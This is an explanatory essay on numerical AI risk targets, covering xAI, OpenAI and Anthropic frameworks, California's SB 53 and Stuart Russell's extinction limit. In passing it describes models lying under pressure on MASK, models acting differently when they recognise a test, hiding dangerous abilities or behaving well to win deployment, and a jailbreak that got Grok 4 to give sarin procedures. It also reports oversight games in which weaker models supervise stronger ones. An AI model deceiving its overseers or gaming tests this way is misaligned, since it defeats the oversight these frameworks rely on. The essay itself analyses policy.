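# Setting numerical targets for AI risk before anyone knows how to meet them

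## What a risk target is, and what can be missing behind it

A risk target is a number that a risk must stay below or fall to. Regulators have long set such numbers for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and in the past few years AI developers, lawmakers and researchers have started writing them for AI. Aircraft engineers had decades of failures to learn from and knew which parts to strengthen. For the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, nobody has a method for reducing the gravest risks to a chosen number, or an agreed way to check whether a developer has succeeded. People disagree about whether to set targets before these exist.

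Proposed risk targets differ in how easily they can be measured and how closely they relate to the harm people fear. In December 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman of OpenAI. He said the chance of human extinction from AI that people would accept is closer to 1 in 100 million per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. That August xAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot Grok, had published a rule that it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate stayed below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Anyone with access to a model can run MASK and get a score, but nobody can directly measure a yearly chance of extinction, because extinction would happen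 at most once and leave no one to record it. Still, Russell's number addresses the harm people fear more directly than a MASK score does.

### Four kinds of target

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples of risk targets from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that stops an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The unit matters as much as the number, because a limit set per flight-hour allows more failures as flying increases. At exactly the aviation limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year can expect one such failure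 a century, and a fleet that flies a hundred times as much can expect one a year.

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss. With about eight billion people alive, a 1-in-100-million yearly chance of extinction comes to roughly 80 expected deaths a year. Few people would regard that risk as equivalent to 80 actual deaths a year, which is one reason to state the likelihood and severity as well as their product.

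A limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm is called a *risk threshold*, and Russell's number is an AI example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, wrote in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. The Forum also called them hard to use, because AI has no long record of accidents and may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

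A limit on AI risk can apply to all the risk a model poses or only to the risk it adds, and developers increasingly prefer to talk about added risk. This complicates targets for AI further, because added risk depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last one, every model can pass while the total risk rises.

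A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which an AI model requires further safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with the stronger protections outlined in its *Safety overview* (2026). A developer can therefore go past a capability threshold if it adds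 safeguards, and "sufficiently minimized" leaves open how much risk may remain. Often the threshold itself is described in words, and the developer uses numbers only in the tests for whether a model fits that description.

Capability thresholds are the most common type in company policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum, mainly because developers find abilities easier to measure than risks. But capabilities are still a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats them as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. How much harm follows from a model's skill at breaking into computers depends on who uses it, for what, and how well their targets defend themselves. The computing power used to train a model is an even rougher proxy. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that computing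 power alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

A *benchmark criterion* is a required score on a named test, such as xAI's limit on MASK. Its weakness is that the danger has to be inferred from the score. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the risk that a powerful system pursues aims its makers did not intend. That may be too harsh, since a system that lies readily is harder to supervise. But xAI gave no argument that a model that lies under pressure 49 per cent of the time is safe while one that lies 51 per cent of the time is not.

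Finally, a *reduction goal* is a promise to cut a harm by a stated share by a stated date. A developer might promise to halve the rate at which its models deceive users by the end of 2028. The Frontier Model Forum's list covers thresholds on computing power, risk, capability and outcomes, but not reduction goals. Unlike a threshold, which applies from the day someone adopts it, a reduction goal allows a harm that is already happening to continue until the deadline. The cut is measured against the starting rate, so the goal depends on a reliable figure for that rate.

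### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most of the AI industry's targets appear in *frontier safety frameworks*, developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A few companies had such policies by early 2024, and the AI Seoul Summit that May brought them closer to being an industry norm. The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that 16 companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately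 mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they had chosen them, and to monitor how close their models came to them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. The text contains no numbers, and each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. According to a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold "has been breached".

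In the fifth commitment, the companies promised to keep investing in their ability to carry out the other four, including how they define thresholds and how well their mitigations work. They had agreed to stay within limits that most of them had not yet set, using methods they expected to have to improve. Governments were in a similar position. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the end of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

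### Intervention, measurement and consequence

A target can lack an intervention that would achieve it, a measurement that would show whether it has been achieved, or a consequence for missing it. These gaps are independent of one another.

Suppose a government banned the sale of any chatbot that skilled testers could talk into giving weapons instructions more than once in 100,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, about 300,000 without a single success would show with 95 per cent confidence that a chatbot met the limit. The threat of lost sales would also give developers a reason to comply. A chatbot that refused every question would pass, but nobody would buy it. Only the intervention is missing, because no known training method reliably gets a useful chatbot to that level against determined attackers.

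Now suppose the limit is on how much a model adds to the yearly chance of a biological attack, with a large fine for exceeding it. A developer can be sure of complying only by not building the model. If it builds and releases the model, the measurement needed to check compliance is missing, because nobody can tell whether the chance has gone up by one in a thousand or one in a million. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that even the baseline is getting harder to establish. As people use AI in more of their work, it is harder to find out how often attackers would have succeeded without it.

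A target xAI set in 2025 is a real example of a missing consequence. In the same policy that contained the MASK limit, xAI committed to having its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It had filters and refusal training to lower the rate, and an internal set of questions to measure it. But if the rate was too high, xAI itself would decide whether to deploy. xAI (2026) dropped the number from the new framework it issued in June 2026.

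AI companies' commitments to act after a breach are generally weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the frameworks of twelve companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* could not agree on what a company should do after a breach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason, at least in principle, to make vague promises.

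### Why the intervention matters most

A *mechanism* is a known intervention that would bring the risk down to the target. A legislature can add a penalty whenever it has the votes, but it cannot create a mechanism that way, and the argument about setting numbers early is mainly about what to do while no mechanism exists. Mechanisms are most lacking for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Stelling and colleagues looked for mitigations against it in the twelve frameworks and mostly found descriptions of open research. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, but a developer with a working remedy for loss of control would have little reason to leave it out.

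Developers who don't know how to meet a risk target tend also to lack a way to measure the risk, because both require knowing how the system can fail. Reactor engineers use fault tree analysis, in which they start from an accident, such as damage to the core, and work backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If they can put a probability on each part failing, they can calculate the probability of the accident and see which part to reinforce. The method depends on being able to list the ways a system can fail, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this can't be done for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings.

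Researchers learn that a remedy works by watching the harm become less frequent, which they cannot do for a catastrophe that has never happened. A laboratory could stumble on a training method that cut the yearly chance of disaster from one in a hundred to one in a million and have great trouble noticing. Testing for warning signs is only a partial solution because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, a difficulty xAI acknowledged in its 2025 policy.

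Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, then calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of them on every criterion. It would get 75 per cent on governance, such as audits and board oversight, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while risk analysis may need methods that are still being developed. None of the twelve scored as high as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

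When the mechanism and the measurement are both missing, a target can become *unfalsifiable*, meaning that no obtainable evidence would show that anyone had missed it. A developer could announce a one-in-a-million limit on the risk of some catastrophe and change nothing, and nobody could show that the limit had been exceeded.

### Four views on what to do

Russell and those who agree with him think the number should be set first, and that developers should have to show they meet it before they go ahead. Others would keep a risk limit but have developers act on things they can measure, such as capability thresholds and test results. Some take a more cautious position, that goals should be ambitious but achievable, so whoever sets one should have at least some idea of how to meet it. Others think it can be rational to adopt a target that nobody expects to reach, because of the work it prompts.

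## The numbers that AI frameworks and laws now contain

All four views concern a number that limits risk, but few of the numbers in company frameworks and laws do that. Most define how much damage counts as a catastrophe, and a few limit a model's score on a test. As of late 2026, no major developer or law appears to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### How xAI's limits came and went

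xAI wrote test scores into its policy and later took them out. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that listed tests in one column and limits in another, with "X%" where each limit would go and an example value in brackets. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, the example was 15 per cent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities, and the best language model of January 2025 had scored 35.4 per cent. For Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges, the example was 30 per cent, and a model had already reached 35 per cent in 2024.

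Each of the six example limits on dangerous knowledge and skills in xAI's draft was lower than the score listed beside it for existing models or human experts. A model about as knowledgeable as its rivals could have met these limits only by refusing to answer. The draft made scoring within them a condition for calling the safeguards adequate. It also allowed xAI to release a model that failed a test if the company expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

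For loss of control, the draft included an example limit of 50 per cent lying on MASK, the honesty test. It also included four measures of what a model appears to value. One was a "corrigibility score", meant to capture whether a model would let people change its values, with an example minimum of 0.2.

xAI had promised an update within three months and took six. The policy of August 2025 no longer had any limits on dangerous knowledge, hacking skill or a model's values. The MASK limit survived at exactly its example value, so a placeholder became the rule. xAI added the limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, and said it planned more thresholds.

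There is a reasonable case for part of this change, because xAI relied on filters to stop people getting help with biological and chemical weapons, so how often a model answers matters more than how much it knows. That doesn't explain why the August policy has no limits on hacking. xAI released Grok 4 in July, between the two documents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it scored above the draft's example limits on hacking tests. The August policy relied instead on outside testers' finding that xAI's models were still worse at hacking than a human professional.

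About a week after publishing the MASK limit, xAI released a model that exceeded it. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, had a reported dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Both points may be true, but the limit made no exception for weaker models or for coding.

xAI's results on the other limit looked better. It reported that Grok 4 answered 0 or 1 per cent of harmful questions, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Yet about a week after the policy came out, a critic asked Grok 4 for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin, and it complied. xAI then blocked the request. A model can do well on a fixed list of questions and still answer harmful ones that aren't on the list.

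### What a MASK score can tell anyone

In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the same question without the role, and the model has lied if the two answers conflict.

MASK measures whether a model will put its instructions above the truth. But people who worry about losing control of AI mostly fear a model that has its own aims and behaves well so that its developers will trust and deploy it. Such a model would have every reason to do well on MASK, so a low rate of lying is little reassurance, though a very high rate is still a bad sign.

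The limit is also looser than it sounds, because a response that isn't a lie may be a refusal or an evasion rather than an honest answer. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied 63 per cent of the time and was honest 14 per cent of the time. The rest were evasions and other responses. A model that lied in 49 per cent of cases and evaded the question in the rest would meet xAI's limit without giving one honest answer.

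xAI kept both limits when it revised the policy in December 2025. It changed its definition of a catastrophe, though. The earlier documents had focused on requests that carried a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The December version used the definition in California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

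By June 2026, xAI had removed both test limits, sixteen months after it had left blanks where the numbers would go. It now says it will go ahead with a model only if the risks are "acceptable", which it doesn't define numerically. The company plans to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but says the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict.

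### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

The June version borrows its terms from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code concerns "systemic risks", which in the companies' documents cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. A developer has to set acceptance criteria for each of these risks and allow a safety margin. It then goes ahead only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. The Code lets the developer choose the criteria and sets no maximum probability of harm.

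OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the same Code and for SB 53, and published it on 28 May, a month before xAI's new version took effect. The framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do. For example, in the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, a model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. In the top tier, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

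OpenAI says that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it gives no probability at which it would refuse to deploy a model. As a precaution, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. This addresses uncertainty about what a model can do, but does not settle how much risk is tolerable once its capabilities are agreed.

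xAI and OpenAI describe the decision in strikingly similar language. Two consecutive sentences on how to judge the risk that remains after safeguards are word for word the same in both documents. They refer to the "scale and probability of harm" and to "appropriate safety margins", with no figure for either. In xAI's case, a policy written to satisfy regulators ended up with fewer numerical limits than the one it replaced.

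### How bad, and how likely

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which the company still calls its foundation, defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability only if, among other conditions, there is a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm, meaning that the company can identify a chain of causes. This condition sets no minimum probability, so the chain could have one chance in ten or one in ten million of happening.

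*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 revision, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards. The severity figure can't determine that level, because safeguards against misuse mainly change how often a harm happens.

The same framework also sets a number for AI self-improvement. One sign that this capability has reached the "Critical" level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to its model o3, which would have to take about four weeks. People can measure elapsed time more easily than a probability of catastrophe, but they would have the result only after research had run at five times its 2024 speed for months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign,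 a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which it gives no number.

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight.

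OpenAI's newer framework, written for regulators, uses nearly the same figures, so the company now works with two definitions. An attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be well over the newer framework's threshold but far below "severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*.

SB 53 uses these figures to determine which risks a developer has to write about, and the developer then explains how it assesses and reduces them. The law does not forbid a developer to exceed the figures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy while companies choose their own risk practices. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A severity figure works reasonably well for getting information because it defines what a company must cover, but it was never meant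 to set how safe a model must be.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would use almost the same figures as the threshold for blocking a model. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

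TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would be fine. Any cut-off has that problem, but a more important one is that this threshold ignores how likely a disaster is. Suppose one model has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 40 people, and another has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing one that kills 1,000. Only the second disaster is big enough to count, even though the first model would kill four people a year on average and the second would kill one every thousand years.

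Someone would then have to decide whether one in a million is "material" under SB 53, or whether the danger is "imminent" under the draft bill. These are different tests. A model that might well help someone build a biological weapon three years from now poses a material risk, but a court might not call that risk imminent.

Under the draft, a federal judge would make the decision. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department, which would have to bring the case, or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The department also could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part about overriding state laws. If Congress passed the rest as drafted, judges ruling case by case might be the first to set a number for an acceptable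 likelihood, or no number might be set at all.

### The search for a probability

Stelling and colleagues looked for this kind of number in their 2025 audit of twelve companies' frameworks. They drew 65 criteria from risk-management practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One researcher did the initial scoring for most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention, 10 per cent on one it barely acknowledged, and 100 per cent on one it met to the highest possible standard. Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18.

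Companies score points for writing commitments down, whether or not the commitments are any good. SaferAI, which ran the audit, had also helped G42 of the United Arab Emirates write its framework, which came third. Neither problem affects the most relevant result much, because that result is about whether a framework includes something at all.

One criterion was whether a company had stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. None had, and the highest score was 10 per cent. OpenAI and Magic, a smaller developer, scored 10 per cent for defining severe harm partly in numbers. Meta scored the same for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research into quantifying risks and benefits.

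Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind stated an acceptable probability of harm in the versions of their frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read. Meta scored 75 per cent for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, but it promised to reduce risks to "moderate" levels without defining the term. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and gave no acceptance criteria for them.

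Google DeepMind had also removed a number from its framework. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The number applied to a capability, so removing it did not change how much risk the company would accept, but it made the threshold harder to check.

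In their audit, Stelling and colleagues may be slightly too harsh in writing that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. xAI's 1-in-20 limit was in the policy they assessed and looks like such a threshold, although xAI never said whether the limit applied when people used jailbreaks.

That limit and the MASK one are the closest any of these documents come to a probability, but they measure how often a model answers or lies on a set of test questions, not the yearly chance of catastrophe. To calculate that chance from them, someone would need to know how many dangerous people ask for help, how much the answers help them and how many go on to succeed. xAI did not publish such a calculation with either limit.

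Some of the frameworks have changed since the audit. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. OpenAI and xAI now say they estimate probabilities, so the remaining step would be to say which estimates are too high.

The table shows which of the three gaps each number has. For the severity figures, "measurement" means a way to estimate how likely such a harm is, since counting deaths afterwards would be comparatively easy. "Intervention" is partial for these figures because developers have some safeguards against misuse and very few against loss of control.

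| Number | What it describes | Intervention | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: lying below 1 in 2 on MASK (dropped by June 2026) | Test score | Partial: honesty training and instructions | Present, for lying under pressure | Missing: xAI released a model that scored 71.9 per cent |
| xAI: answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions (dropped by June 2026) | Test score | Present: filters and refusal training | Present, but on xAI's own private questions | Missing: xAI decides |
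| OpenAI: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severity | Partial | Missing | Partial: no deployment until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI: a generation of AI progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Capability | Missing: no safeguards specified when OpenAI set the number | Present, but months late | Present on paper: a halt to development until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
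| SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Severity | Partial | Missing | Missing for the risk itself; fines if a company breaks its own framework |
| Anthropic's draft bill: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Severity | Partial | Missing | Present if enacted: a court can block the model |

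## The view that the number should come first

Stuart Russell proposes a limit on the risk of extinction, a kind of number that company frameworks and laws leave out. He bases it on a risk that people already live with, without asking what developers can achieve. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes his argument that if one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. This limit is only 10 to 100 times lower, although extinction is far worse than a meltdown.

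The meltdown figure varies between accounts. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports a talk in Munich in which the figure was one in a million and the extinction limit was still 1 in 100 million. PC Gamer quotes Russell's testimony in the Musk lawsuit, in which he compared the limit with the background risk from asteroids. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. Russell seems more certain of the conclusion than of any particular argument for it.

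US regulators set a looser limit than either meltdown figure. A reactor design must be shown to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation that draws on nuclear practice. The figure of one in a million matches a guideline that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 1986 for a large release of radioactivity, which may be what Russell had in mind. Real reactors have done worse than any of these figures. At least five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one meltdown every 4,000 reactor-years.

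If Russell had started from the core-damage figure and lowered it by the same factor, his limit would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. No AI company could show that it meets that limit either.

### How far AI is from the limit

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That range follows from a 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century. If the annual chance of extinction is r, the chance of surviving 100 years is (1 − r)^100. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives r = 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105 per cent a year. This is roughly 100,000 times the looser limit, 1 in 100 million, and a million times the stricter one.

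The century is an assumption, and experts often give no period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, but gives no period. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put it at over 10 per cent within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, but that phrase may include disasters that people survive.

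Other estimates are much lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) cites an average forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of about a 3 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. It lists the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic, as below 0.01 per cent. The table applies the same formula to these figures, using a period of about 75 years for the last two.

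| Total chance | Period | Chance per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 10% | 10 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 0.0105% | 10,500 |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 |
| 3% | 75 years | 0.041% | 41,000 |
| 0.01% | 75 years | 0.00013% | 130 |

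Koch says AI misses the limit by a factor of ten million, which is right only if the whole 10 per cent risk falls in a single year. A 10 per cent risk would have to be spread over about ten million years to meet the looser limit.

An even spread is also unrealistic, because most of the danger would probably come in the few years when someone first builds systems able to overpower people. A limit on the total chance might be clearer for the decision to build such systems. Russell's looser limit, kept for a century, allows a total chance of about one in a million.

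As the last row of the table shows, a developer could agree with LeCun that the danger is negligible and still be up to 130 times over the limit. Regulators therefore don't have to decide which expert is right, but no expert's opinion could show that a developer had complied.

Russell testified that he didn't know where the widely quoted estimates came from. The multiples therefore compare a limit with guesses, so "100,000 times too dangerous" sounds more like a measurement than it is. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody has given a good reason to think the risk is anywhere near the limit.

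### Who has to prove what

Russell puts the burden of proof on the provider. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) told senators that nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches all come under one principle: the provider must show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it. If that's not possible, he said, "so be it."

According to Russell, AI companies reply that there shouldn't be any limit on risk because they don't know how to comply with one. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (Stellar Moments, 2026) summarises his answer, which imagines that the aviation industry had bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aircraft. The birds keep eating people, and when the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the companies say they can't offer any because they don't know how the birds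 work. Nobody would take this as a reason to drop the requirement. In most industries, a maker's ignorance of how its product might fail counts against the product.

Consent also matters. A test pilot chooses to fly an untried aircraft, but people who never use AI would die along with everyone else in an extinction caused by AI. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports that Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play Russian roulette with every human being.

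*Affirmative safety* proposes that a regulator set the acceptable level for each major risk and that the developer make a positive case that its work stays below that level. The case would draw on the model's behaviour, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. It would also cover the company itself, including its security against theft and its plans for an emergency. A model that hid a dangerous ability during testing would pass under a typical capability threshold, but under affirmative safety the developer would have to explain why its tests would have caught the deception, and it would not get permission if it couldn't.

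Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this criticism of test-based rules in general. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety tests rest on assumptions that developers rarely defend, such as that they have thought of all the important threats and that their testers have brought out a model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify these assumptions, as well as when a test finds danger.

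The obvious objection is that a limit nobody can meet is effectively a ban. Russell partly agrees, but he thinks the ban could end. He told Whitworth that he is less pessimistic than MIRI's leaders because he believes someone could build safe superintelligence by following a "long, narrow, difficult" path that companies aren't taking. He also points out that many of AI's benefits, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, don't require a system that matches people at everything.

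Russell himself raised a harder problem in 2023, when he told the senators that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. A limit on probability avoids this problem because it doesn't require specifying which systems are dangerous, but someone then has to work out the probability.

Russell expects strict rules to push developers towards research on controlling AI. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes him as saying that people in the companies admit they don't know how to control superhuman AI and are "not really even working on it", because they have to keep up with competitors. A limit binding every company would weaken that excuse. US lawmakers made a similar bet on carmakers in the Clean Air Act of 1970.

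### Fixing the limit in advance

A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk remains is acceptable. If a limit already exists, the company at least has to break it or change it in public. It also helps if someone else sets the limit, since a company can drop its own, as xAI did with both of its limits within a year of adopting them.

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed a version of this based on the first atomic bomb test. Before that test, in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he had decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In May 2025 Tegmark told the Guardian that companies building superintelligence should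 calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. He hoped that if several companies arrived at a shared figure, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT attempted part of such a calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play games in which one side tries to supervise or catch the other, and estimated how often supervision would work as the gap in ability grew. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. At a gap of 400, where the stronger chess player would score about ten points from eleven games, supervision worked 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in three others. Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at about 90 per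 cent. The games are very different from controlling a superintelligence, so the figure is very rough, but other researchers can at least check the steps and dispute them.

Compton's story is less reassuring than it seems. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical work, later said that the physics had ruled out the fire altogether and rejected the tale of a three-in-a-million risk. An estimate that falls just under a limit chosen beforehand is also suspicious. Fixing the limit first keeps people from moving it later, but they can still adjust the estimate to fit, especially when there is no settled way to estimate the risk.

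### How much risk society accepts

Russell wants the limit to reflect what people would accept, which can be estimated in several ways. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, with the first formal frameworks for risk analysis. Starr tried to infer what people accept from accident statistics. In 1969 he concluded that they accept about 1,000 times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, and that they accept more risk when the benefit is larger. The first finding supports a very strict limit for AI, but the second gives developers an argument for a looser one.

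Economists have taken up the second point. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford found that under one common assumption about how people value extra income, they would accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction for very fast growth. If they value extra income less as they get richer, the chance they would accept falls steeply. *The Economics of p(doom)* analyzes a similar choice for a benevolent planner, who in some cases would prefer not to build transformative AI at all.

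*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues for a much stricter limit. It starts from a British policy on nuclear waste, under which a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people is unacceptable. The policy therefore allows about five expected deaths every million years. For extinction to carry the same expected toll, its yearly probability would have to be about 1 in a million billion, and the paper argues that the limit should be far lower still. Its limit is at least ten million times stricter than Russell's looser one, although both come from analogies with nuclear safety.

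So appealing to what society accepts doesn't produce a single number. The choice of limit matters less for now, because a developer that can't show its risk is below 1 in 1,000 would fail almost any of these limits. It would matter a great deal if developers learned to estimate the risk well.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* treats existential risk from AI as speculative, and the reason it gives for public limits doesn't depend on that risk. It argues that where the public has not decided how much harm is tolerable, AI companies end up deciding instead.

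### Where aviation and nuclear power got their numbers

Older industries mostly did not decide how much risk was acceptable and then find a way to meet that limit, though Russell's comparison suggests they did.

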